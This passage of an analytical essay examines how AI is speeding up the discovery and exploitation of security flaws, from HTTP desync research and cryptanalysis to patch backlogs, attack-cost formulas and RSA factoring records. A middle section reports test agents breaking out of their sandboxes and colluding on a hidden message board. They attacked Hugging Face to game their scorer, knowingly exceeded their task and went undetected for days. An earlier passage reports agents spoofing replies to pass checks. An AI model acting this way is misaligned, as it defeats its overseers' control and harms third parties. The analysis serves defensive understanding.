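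Kettle first checked whether models could rediscover a technique he had invented but never published. The technique uses the back-end server's length limit to measure whether the front-end server has altered part of a request. When he asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time how to detect such changes, they never suggested it. When he narrowed the question to rule out an easier answer, they suggested it 5% of the time.

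He then gave the models an older trick that had inspired his technique, and the success rate fell back to 0%. The old trick involved timing and a length limit, and the models focused on the timing. Shortly before publishing, he repeated the test with newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 30% of the time with the hint.

Even a 5% success rate can be useful to someone who can recognize the right answer, because 59 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 30%, nine attempts are enough. The test covered a single technique, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the models had improved.

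#### From 138 specifications to 700 vulnerable sites

When Kettle asked directly for new ways to attack a web server, the model mostly produced old ones, many of which seemed to come from his own research. Some were obscure enough that a newcomer might have thought they were new.

He got better results by giving the model unusual material to work from. He took 138 specifications, the documents that define how web and email systems should communicate, and split them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. He then had the model write one to five test requests inspired by each fragment. After removing duplicates, he had 30,000 requests.

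The system tested them automatically on 30,000 websites. It sent an ordinary request that always got the same reply, then sent a candidate over a separate connection and checked whether the reply to the ordinary request changed. The test did not specify what a wrong reply would look like, so it could detect kinds of interference Kettle did not know existed. The system found about 700 vulnerable targets.

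The most successful candidate exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's. It was inspired by a line about how to read a server's reply, which Kettle would normally have skipped because attackers send requests rather than replies. The model's full version of the idea failed everywhere, but a simpler version worked on software from several makers, which makes it a new technique rather than a bug in one maker's software.

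The models were much worse at proving that a flaw could harm anyone. They mistook normal server behavior for a vulnerability, as beginners do, and some agents got around the checks by presenting their own reply as the victim's. The false alarms stopped when Kettle eventually gave the final decision to ordinary code that the agents could not change. In a side project, an agent proposed sixteen ways to make one kind of attack more reliable, and the system tried them all and found one that worked.

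#### Shared-Parser Confusion

The system also gave a model the evidence for each success and asked what might explain it and whether the explanation had wider consequences. When the model considered the line about replies, it noted that a server that uses the same code to read requests and replies might apply a rule for replies to a request. Sometimes it also suggested that a request could exploit any feature meant for processing replies. Kettle validated the idea, which he calls Shared-Parser Confusion, and considers it one of the project's most significant discoveries.

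Shared-Parser Confusion is probably the best candidate so far for a new class of attack proposed by an AI. It breaks the assumption that a server reads requests using only the rules for requests, whereas desync attacks break the assumption that two servers divide a stream of requests in the same way. The main repair for desync attacks is to stop using an old version of the web's protocol between the two servers. That would not stop a server from using the same code to read requests and replies, so the idea appears to pass the repair test too.

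Kettle did find a partial precedent. The researcher Orange Tsai had published a related attack on Apache, a widely used web server, but had not generalized it to other software. The model made the connection only intermittently, and Kettle wrote that neither he nor the system would have made the discovery without the other. The models generally made useful small connections but missed larger ones that he could see, even when he pushed them.

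The project led to the discovery of another possible new class, in which one request gets two replies. The discovery followed a chain of accidents that began with a bug in his testing software, and he has not yet shown that anyone could use it to do harm.

### Attacks on ciphers

Experts study important ciphers for years, so an AI has fewer careless mistakes to find in them than in ordinary software. But Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos had found weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

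The main discovery was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Mythos, working largely on its own, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. For HAWK's smallest test version, this cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process. The attack remains impractical against larger versions, but Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, called it a meaningful break. It lowers one larger version's estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108, making that version at least a million times easier to attack.

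Mythos also removed a guessing step from an attack on the AES cipher, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The attack works on only seven of AES's ten rounds and needs an impractical number of chosen messages. Aumasson saw no threat to AES and thought it was perhaps more significant that Mythos had found no stronger attack.

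The attack on HAWK uses a new technique, although cryptographers have long searched similar schemes for hidden symmetries. The attack does not affect the other candidates in NIST's process. The AES result is a smaller advance because it improves an existing attack. Neither result resembles differential cryptanalysis, which broke several ciphers by unrelated designers.

*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, August 2026) describes AI agents that found failures in eight published cryptographic designs. One design, an electronic voting system, was supposed to stop voters from proving how they had voted, so that nobody could buy their votes. Two mistakes recurred. Some designs exposed a mathematical relation that they needed to hide, and some security arguments relied on a different probability distribution from the one claimed. The failures were all in what the designs built on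 top of hard mathematical problems. Like most human attackers, the agents succeeded without solving those problems, and they mostly found new instances of familiar kinds of attack.

The autumn's most ambitious result did attack a hard problem, module learning with errors, which underlies two American standards for encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on the problem. An internal research version of Claude had found a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves it faster than any earlier method. AI models also wrote formal proofs of the papers' 132 main theorems, which the Lean proof system checked (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*).

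The new algorithm beats older attacks only when the keys are far larger than anyone uses. An MIT cryptographer said that it would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The technique is new, but cryptographers already knew that someone might find a faster way to solve the problem. It may be the most original mathematics of the group, but it is currently no use to attackers.

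### Recombination and the cost of checking ideas

| Finding | Place on the scale | How people could tell it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Memory flaws that Mythos found | New instances | A standard tool detects invalid uses of memory |
| Failures in eight cryptographic designs | Mostly new instances | The agents supply an exact example of each failure |
| The best desync candidates | New techniques | The reply to another request changes |
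| The attack on HAWK | New technique | It recovers a secret key from the smallest version |
| The quantum algorithm | New technique | Software checks the proofs |
| Shared-Parser Confusion | Arguably a new class | An expert recognized its importance |

The record mostly fits the common view that AI models only recombine what they have read. The model produced the desync candidates by combining lines from public specifications with a known style of attack, and when it had no unusual material to work from, it repeated old attacks.

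But human inventors recombine ideas too. Kettle adapted his unpublished technique from one of his earlier tricks, and he calls reading specifications for inspiration a classic method among researchers. Spectre combined two familiar processor features, and Rowhammer exploited a reliability problem that memory manufacturers already knew about. So an AI that could only recombine might still have found several of the attack classes discovered before 2018. It could also consider far more combinations than a person could. Kettle's 15,000 fragments alone form about 112 million pairs.

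Recombination cannot supply physical facts that nobody has recorded. Most combinations are also worthless, so the cost of finding the good ones matters a great deal. If one idea in 10,000 worked (an invented figure) and a computer could test each idea for one cent, a discovery would cost about $100. It would cost about $1 million if an expert had to spend an hour on each idea at $100 an hour. Every finding in the table except Shared-Parser Confusion had some form of automatic or mechanical check. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose topics where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult.

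If the speed of invention depends mainly on how easily attacks can be tested, AI should invent them fastest against targets it can copy and test in private, such as open-source software. It should be slower in biology, where a test may take a laboratory and several days. Persuading a particular official may be even harder to practice, because a failed attempt could alert the official. Defenders could therefore try to slow invention by making attacks harder to test.

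This would help less against a superintelligence, which might guess better and so need far fewer tests. If one in 100 of its ideas worked, the cost would fall to $10,000 per discovery, even at the expert's hourly rate.

### What weaker models can show about a superintelligence

A system far below superintelligence, with one expert's help, has already proposed what is arguably a new class of attack, so it would be hard to argue that a superintelligence could not find one. This directly supports the critics' premise that a superintelligence would search beyond the limits of human designers, although it does not show how far beyond.

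A present-day model's failures are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would fail to do. In May, curl's maintainers could truthfully say they had never seen an AI report a new kind of flaw. Three months later, Kettle described Shared-Parser Confusion. The hint that had lowered older models' success rate to 0% helped a newer model reach 30%.

AI's discoveries also provide some evidence about *q*, the share of inadequate defenses that humans fail to break. OpenSSL, OpenBSD and HAWK had all looked secure after years of human testing, which suggests that *q* was high for defenses of these kinds. AES suggests a lower *q*, since it withstood both people and Mythos. But as with the historical cases, nobody can calculate *q* from a list that overrepresents successful attacks.

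The list also cannot show how many classes of attack remain undiscovered. If only a few remain, defenders might be able to use their own AI tools to find them and fix the weaknesses they exploit. If many remain, a superintelligence could keep finding new ones after each fix.

The record may also leave out the strangest ideas. Kettle's automatic test could detect interference of any kind, but he had to judge the broader concepts himself. If a model had proposed something as unfamiliar as an air conditioner would have been in the eleventh century, he might reasonably have discarded it as nonsense. This probably happens rarely with models that still make beginners' mistakes, but it could happen often with a superintelligence, and reviewers would then underestimate how much it had discovered.

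## Attacks at machine speed and in parallel, 2025 and 2026

A superintelligence could defeat many defenses without inventing new techniques. It could exploit known flaws before defenders install the fixes, or attack more places at once than they can watch. AI agents already have both advantages to some degree. In July 2026, hundreds of them worked together to break into a real company. But attackers that year used only a small fraction of the flaws that AI was finding.

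### The exposure window

A system is exposed from the moment an attacker can use a flaw until the owner installs the fix. Counting from the day the flaw becomes public, let *a* be the number of days before the attacker has a working exploit and *d* the number of days before the owner has installed the fix. Then

exposure = *d* − *a*,

or zero if the owner finishes first.

Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a fix (the figures in this example are invented). An attacker who needs 10 days to write an exploit has 20 days to use it, and one who needs a single day has 29. The change is bigger for flaws that are harder to exploit. If writing an exploit used to take 120 days, the company always installed the fix in time. If AI cuts that work to two days, each of these flaws exposes the company for 28 days.

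When an attacker finds the flaw before anyone else, *a* is negative, and even an owner who installs the fix within minutes of its release has already been exposed for some time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that installs every patch within 30 days is well ahead of that median, but many attacks come much sooner. Of the nearly 500 exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in those six months, attackers were using about 23% on or before the day of publication and about 200 within 31 days.

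But the fastest attacks had not become more common. The share exploited by publication day was down from 29% in 2025, and the number exploited within a month held steady. So the fall in the median probably comes mostly from flaws that attackers used to take much longer to exploit. AI could explain this if it were making awkward flaws practical to exploit, but VulnCheck's figures do not show the cause.

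### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Owners also have to wait for someone to write the fix. Suppose a software project receives 60 reports of real flaws a week and its developers can fix 50 (again, invented figures). The backlog grows by 10 a week. After a year, 520 flaws are waiting, and a new report will take more than ten weeks to reach the front of the queue. If a better AI tool raises reports to 80 a week without speeding up repairs, the backlog grows three times as fast.

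A backlog is less dangerous if developers fix the worst flaws first, and a flaw does no harm if no attacker can find it. But an attacker with a similar AI tool will find many of the same flaws, and needs only one that the developers have not yet fixed.

Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and then 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. Microsoft can assign more engineers to the work, but much of the internet depends on software that volunteers maintain. OpenAI acknowledged that June, in *Patch the Planet* (2026), that many maintainers already had more reports to sort through in the same limited time. The program it announced relies partly on human labor, because security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them.

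Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software. In VulnCheck's study, Patrick Garrity could trace only 126 published entries in the public vulnerability catalog to the project. The difference doesn't measure how many flaws remain unfixed, because some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, and developers can fix a flaw without creating an entry for it. But even if only a tenth of the findings were real, separate flaws, there would be about 18 for every entry traced to the project.

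### What 1,200 agents can speed up

Attackers can also save time by dividing the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers divide the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose 5% of an attack has to happen in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. With 1,200 agents, the speed-up is

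1/(0.05 + 0.95/1,200) ≈ 19.7.

An attack that would take one agent 100 days would take 1,200 agents about five days. Adding more agents barely helps after that.

| Agents | Speed-up if 5% is sequential | Speed-up if 1% is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,200 | 19.7 | 92 |
| 1 million | 20 | 100 |

To go faster, an attacker has to shorten the sequential part of the attack, for example by using agents that think faster. A superintelligence could presumably do this too. But some of the sequential time is spent waiting for the target to respond or restart, which even a clever attacker has to do.

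The search for a way in usually has a very small sequential part, since agents can look in different places independently. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way in on any given day, one agent will need about 1,000 days on average. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds on the first day is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

The successful agent can then tell the others.

Amdahl's law limits defenders in the same way. Suppose human review and waiting for a quiet night to restart the machines take up a quarter of the time from reporting a flaw to installing its fix. Even if AI wrote and tested the fix instantly, the whole process would be only four times as fast.

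### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in about five days. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

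OpenAI had assumed that separate sandboxes would keep the agents separate. But every sandbox got its software packages from the same internal service, which was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages. Even flawless sandboxes would not have prevented this. The agents also reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the same service.

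OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents tried to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

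#### How the agents worked together

One agent acted as a manager. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. The agents developed signals for claiming a task or telling others to stop, though they still duplicated work and got into conflicts.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but produce information for the rest. The manager appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of computing budget and persuade them to take part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. An agent working alone cannot ruin its own task in an experiment and then use the result. Amdahl's law does not account for this advantage,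 because it assumes that many workers do the same job as one, only faster.

Having more agents did not help with a mistake they shared. Within hours of the first message, they had found a general way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would check how they got the answers, so instead of simply submitting them, they spent days looking for ways around a check that OpenAI had never implemented.

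#### Thirteen hours, eight days

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early on Saturday, July 11, it found a way to get private data out of a Hugging Face server. Another agent confirmed the result, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. According to OpenAI, the agents then went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, July 13. A security team that worked only on weekdays would have missed most of the attack.

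OpenAI took longer. Its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, eight days after the intrusion began, and its staff connected their own agents to the break-in the next day. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test but advised that the run didn't need to stop.

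In early July the agents' activity overloaded the package service, and OpenAI took it offline. The company removed a shared credential, blocked the openings it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. By the next evening the agents had a new message board. The repairs had left the agents connected to a common service. OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment, which is a much better repair because the agents' method depended on a shared resource.

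OpenAI also argues that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but Hugging Face could not control whether the models attacking it had guardrails.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits to understand the attack afterward. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A defender trying to understand an attack of this size while it was still happening would be in a much worse position.

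### PHP in October, Java in November

On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that would let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reported that researchers had found the flaws partly with an OpenAI model. People had overlooked them for well over a decade, and the security company Wiz said that proving anyone could exploit them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". AI can make it practical to exploit flaws this difficult.

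A small group of PHP's maintainers had known about at least one bug behind the crisis for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

Details leaked before the fix was ready. The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks, and its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a request, received about 16 hours before the fix came out, that resembled an attack. A website owner who installed the fix immediately would still have been exposed for those 16 hours. Going offline was the only complete protection. Some of Wikipedia's services and the forum 4chan did so until they had patched their systems, but a hospital might not be able to.

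The expected catastrophe did not follow, at least in the first weeks. OffSeq saw attempts from only nine addresses in 48 hours, and its decoys could not show whether those attempts would have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described real exploitation on a limited scale. Ferreira's headline in early November described the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with such limited activity. By December 3, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

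The lack of mass attacks does not settle Irei's question. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) recounts that owners around the world rushed to install the fixes, and their speed may be why little happened that month. Or attackers may have found the flaws too difficult to use. The fixes were also incomplete in one respect. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same route into PHP a month later.

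The Java case went more smoothly. Calif, a security startup, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find a series of flaws in Java, the programming language used for much of the software in banks, airlines and hospitals. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that Calif told Oracle, which develops Java, in October and that Oracle released a fix in November. Between those dates, Calif worked with government agencies in five countries, while Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped coordinate the repairs.

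Keeping the flaws secret until a fix existed gave Java's users a better chance to protect themselves than PHP's users had, but it did little to shorten the time needed to install the fix. Ninety percent of Fortune 500 companies use Java, often deep inside other software, and each has to find and update its own copies. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what Oracle changed. If another AI had found the same flaws in October and not disclosed them, Java's users would have been exposed to attack during the month of coordination.

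### How many of the flaws attackers used

VulnCheck's study is the best evidence that finding flaws faster has not yet led to many more attacks. Garrity counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and published in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws published in the period. They had exploited one of the 126 entries from Project Glasswing. Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

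With only 14 cases, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The period was also a bit early to answer the question. CyberScoop points out that Project Glasswing began in April and that Microsoft and OpenAI did not unveil similar programs until May. If exploitation typically takes around 80 days, attackers had not yet had time to exploit most of the flaws published in May and June that they eventually would.

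A constant exploitation rate is also less reassuring when the number of flaws is growing. If AI helped people find ten times as many flaws and attackers still exploited 1.3% of them, the number exploited would rise from 14 to about 140. Garrity found that, as of June, early exploitation had not kept pace with the number of published flaws.

The study, like the list of historical attacks, leaves out flaws whose finders kept them secret, and this is its main limitation for judging a superintelligence. The 1.3% therefore helps us estimate the danger of publishing the flaws defenders find, but very little of what a hostile AI could do with flaws it kept secret.

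Britain's NCSC didn't see a comparable surge at first either. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a matching rise in attacks, and Martin reported the same in early November. By November 24, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the rise may have taken time to show up in its evidence.

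The new attacks were faster and cheaper than earlier ones but exploited no new weaknesses. According to Martin, the agency said that AI hacking tools search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. Attackers reportedly used one of the tools, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October. The tools are noisy for now and so easy to detect, but the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier. It judged that good ordinary security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

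A week later the agency sounded more alarmed. In a December 1 post, it called the results of the Zero Energy test, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two posts are compatible, because the first describes what criminals were doing with cheap tools and the second describes what the best models could do in a laboratory. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the agency's advice as connecting less to the internet and installing fixes within hours, which is a big change for organizations used to taking weeks.

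### Which defenses have to wait for a person

A faster attacker gains most against defenses that need someone to notice, decide and act while the attack is under way.

| Defense | Does someone have to act during the attack? | Effect of a faster attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe or proved code | No | None on the flaws it rules out |
| A system with no network connection | No | None on attacks over a network |
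| Air filters that run all the time | No | None |
| Credentials that expire automatically | No | Attacker may finish before they expire |
| Installing a newly published fix | Usually | Longer exposure |
| Staff who investigate alarms | Yes | Attack may be over before they finish |
| Taking a website offline | Usually | More damage before it closes |
| Isolating after a positive disease test | Yes | Little, since the disease spreads at its own pace |

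As the last row shows, thinking faster does not speed up everything an attacker depends on. An engineered virus still has to multiply inside people and pass between them, so a society has days to respond to an outbreak even if a superintelligence designed the virus in minutes. Attacking in parallel would still help the attacker, since many releases at once would leave less time to respond than a single release.

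Defenders can move some of the lower rows into the upper half by letting software act without waiting for permission, such as by disconnecting a machine whose behavior suddenly changes. Hugging Face's attackers needed up to 13 hours to spread from the first machine. That gives people little time to respond, but a program can cut a connection in a second. The program still has to recognize the attack, and this can be harder than reacting quickly, as OpenAI's experience in June suggests, when the staff on call had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

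Automatic responses also create new risks. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can cause one deliberately, and a hospital that disconnects itself causes some of the disruption the attacker wanted. Chismon, the NCSC official who expects AI to favor attackers in the short term, began his explanation with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An attacker's AI can try things even if most of them fail, while a defender's AI works on systems that people are using, so its owner has to answer for every mistake.

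Installing fixes automatically involves the same trade-off. CrowdStrike's faulty update did so much damage because it reached millions of machines before anyone noticed the error. An owner who waits a day to see whether a fix causes trouble elsewhere avoids most such accidents but stays exposed to attackers for another day, which becomes more dangerous as attackers get faster.

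## How much time a higher cost of attack buys

A burglar with enough time and the right tools can get through almost any front door. A lock that takes ten minutes to pick still protects the house if the burglar would rather try next door, or if a neighbor will probably walk past within ten minutes. Most practical security rests on the same reasoning: nothing is unbreakable, but people don't make attacks that cost more than they yield. An attacker goes ahead only if

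*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose criminals expect a $1 million ransom from a hospital and have a 10% chance of getting in. The attempt is worth up to $100,000 to them. If better security raises the cost to $200,000, they will look for another victim, even though they could still break in.

This reasoning works much less well against a superintelligence that wants to take over the world. Control of the world would be worth almost any cost to it, and it could not get that control by attacking an easier victim. Cost would still limit which attacks it could carry out at a given moment, but if its resources and abilities were growing, a higher cost would only postpone the attack.

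### A formula for the delay

Suppose an attack costs *C* today, which the attacker can just afford, and hardening multiplies the work by *k*. The attacker's output per dollar doubles every *D* months, so after *t* months the hardened attack costs

*kC* / 2^(*t*/*D*).

The cost falls back to *C* when 2^(*t*/*D*) = *k*, which gives

delay = *D* × log₂(*k*).

| Hardening (*k*) | *D* = 24 months | *D* = 6 months | *D* = 1 month |
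|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 years | 20 months | 3.3 months |
| 100 | 13 years | 40 months | 6.6 months |
| 1 million | 40 years | 10 years | 20 months |

Even a lot of extra hardening gives defenders little extra time, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Making the attack a million times harder instead of a hundred times harder triples the delay. The attacker's rate of improvement matters much more. Nobody knows what *D* would be for a superintelligence, but it might be very small for an AI that was improving itself.

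A growing budget shortens the delay further. If output per dollar and the attacker's budget both double every six months, the attacker's total output doubles every three months. Making an attack a hundred times more expensive then delays the attacker by 20 months, instead of the 40 months it would with a fixed budget.

Estimates like "this would take a hundred years" are misleading for the same reason, since they assume the attacker uses today's tools throughout. An attacker that starts now, spends at a steady rate, and switches to better tools as they appear would finish a hundred-year job in about 43 months at *D* = 6 and in under ten months at *D* = 1.

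The model also assumes smooth progress, which is probably its weakest point. No doubling time fits the sudden jump between OpenAI's models in the Zero Energy test very well.

### The attacker pays for the cheapest route

An attacker with several ways in will choose the cheapest, so the cost of an attack is

*C* = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ).

Suppose a company wants to protect an AI model's weights. Hacking its servers would cost an attacker $1 million, and bribing an employee would cost $3 million (invented figures). The company makes hacking a hundred times more expensive. The attacker now bribes someone for $3 million, so the effective value of *k* is 3. At *D* = 6, the company has gained less than ten months, though it may think it has gained 40. To gain all 40, it would have to block every route that costs less than $100 million or make it at least that expensive. There may be many such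 routes. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions 38 meaningfully distinct ways to attack. It summarizes a report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote with the research organization RAND.

Routes of attack also get cheaper at different rates. If AI halves the cost of hacking every six months while bribery stays at $3 million, hacking will be the cheapest route again after about 30 months. A defender who secures only the cheapest route will have to do so again each time the cheapest route changes.

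Some attacks bypass the protected object. A thief who can't get a model's weights might steal the methods used to train it and build a similar one. RAND has extended its work to these methods and considers them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Address randomization and a barrier of fixed size

Return-oriented programming builds an attack from a program's own code, so the attacker must know where that code is in memory. Address randomization moves the code to a random place each time the program starts. Shacham, Page and colleagues tested this defense on the Apache web server in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004). Their attack succeeded in 216 seconds on average.

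The computers of the time used 32-bit addresses, which allowed only about 65,536 possible positions. An attacker who tries them one by one needs about half that many guesses, so finishing in 216 seconds takes roughly 150 guesses a second. The attack was easier because Apache restarted after each wrong guess with the code in the same place. The test server also accepted up to 150 connections at once, which many programs would not allow.

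Moving the code again after every guess adds at most one bit of security. With *N* positions, an attacker who can rule out each wrong guess needs (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the code keeps moving, the average is *N*, or about twice as many, and the attack would take about seven minutes. Shacham and colleagues concluded that the defense's only benefit on 32-bit machines was to slow the spread of worms a little.

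The formula assumes that the attacker could only just afford the attack before the defense was hardened. Under that assumption, raising the cost by a factor of tens of thousands would buy years of delay. But if the attack cost almost nothing to begin with, it can still cost almost nothing after a 30,000-fold increase.

Computers with 64-bit addresses have room for much more randomness. With 40 bits of randomness, the same guessing would take about 115 years. Attackers therefore take an easier route and look for a separate flaw that reveals where the code is. One such leak can remove most or all of the protection at once.

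### Key length and the RSA records

Defenders can do much better when they control the size of the barrier. Adding *b* bits to a random key costs the user almost nothing and multiplies the work of guessing it by *k* = 2^*b*, so

delay = *D* × *b*.

Going from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key adds 64 years of protection at *D* = 6 and almost 11 years at *D* = 1. The attacker would probably reach physical limits first. Counting through every 256-bit key would take over ten billion times the energy the sun will emit in its lifetime, even if an ordinary computer ran at the temperature of outer space and used the theoretical minimum energy for each step.

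RSA keys are different because nobody has to guess them. The attacker factors a large public number *N*, and the best known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps. This grows more slowly than 2^*b*, so RSA needs longer keys. According to *New RSA number factored*, an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key that an attacker has to guess.

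Researchers test these estimates by factoring challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3, 2026, and *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) describes factoring an 896-bit number with Claude on September 19. The 896-bit computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $400,000 at market prices. The table uses that price and the formula to estimate the cost at other lengths. The 512-bit figure instead comes from Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which reports a run using a different algorithm.

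| RSA key length (bits) | Work relative to the 896-bit record | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | (different algorithm) | $2,400 |
| 829 | 0.15 | $60,000 |
| 862 | 0.4 | $150,000 |
| 896 | 1 | $400,000 |
| 1,024 | 30 | $12 million |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | $14 quadrillion |

Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion and the key owner's by perhaps eight. At *D* = 6, it would take 35 doublings, or more than 17 years, for the cost of breaking a 2,048-bit key to fall to what breaking the 896-bit key cost. At *D* = 1, it would take about three years. An attacker with a thousand times more money would need only ten fewer doublings.

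AI's contribution in September was to the engineering. Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reported at the time that early accounts conflicted over whether Lu had used AI at all. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, credits AI coding agents in both cases with adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

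This is reassuring about the formula but less so about the old record. That record stood for six and a half years and then fell twice in 16 days, so it had probably been out of date for some time because nobody had bothered to do the work. Someone with a motive could have passed 829 bits quietly. Weis also used machines that would otherwise have been idle, so the market price overstates what the attack cost. An attacker with access to a large data center might also pay very little.

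### How a better method removes the margin

The estimate for a 2,048-bit key depends on attackers having no better method than the known one. If they find a better one, the delay formula no longer describes their progress. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the HAWK signature scheme that removed 26 doublings at once for the smallest version, or 13 years of delay at *D* = 6.

Mathematicians have also had to revise their beliefs about which problems take exponential time. In October 2026, AI-written proofs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic puzzle cannot be solved in much less than exponential time. Within a day, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) used the same method to prove a new upper bound on the time needed to factor a number. For any whole number *k*, however large, the algorithm factors every *n*-bit number in at most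 *C*ₖ × 2^(*n*/*k*) steps, where *C*ₖ is a constant that depends only on *k*. The best earlier guarantee for an algorithm that makes no random choices was about 2^(*n*/5) steps. The result does not make RSA easier to break in practice, because the number field sieve is already faster than the new bound requires and the constants could be enormous. But it is a reason not to treat exponential difficulty as a permanent property of a problem, since it often reflects only the methods people know.

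On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web traffic and messaging, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already recommended the same alternatives. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) points out that no public paper explains how bad the problem is, so outsiders cannot calculate how much delay is left.

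### The attackers that RAND's levels assume

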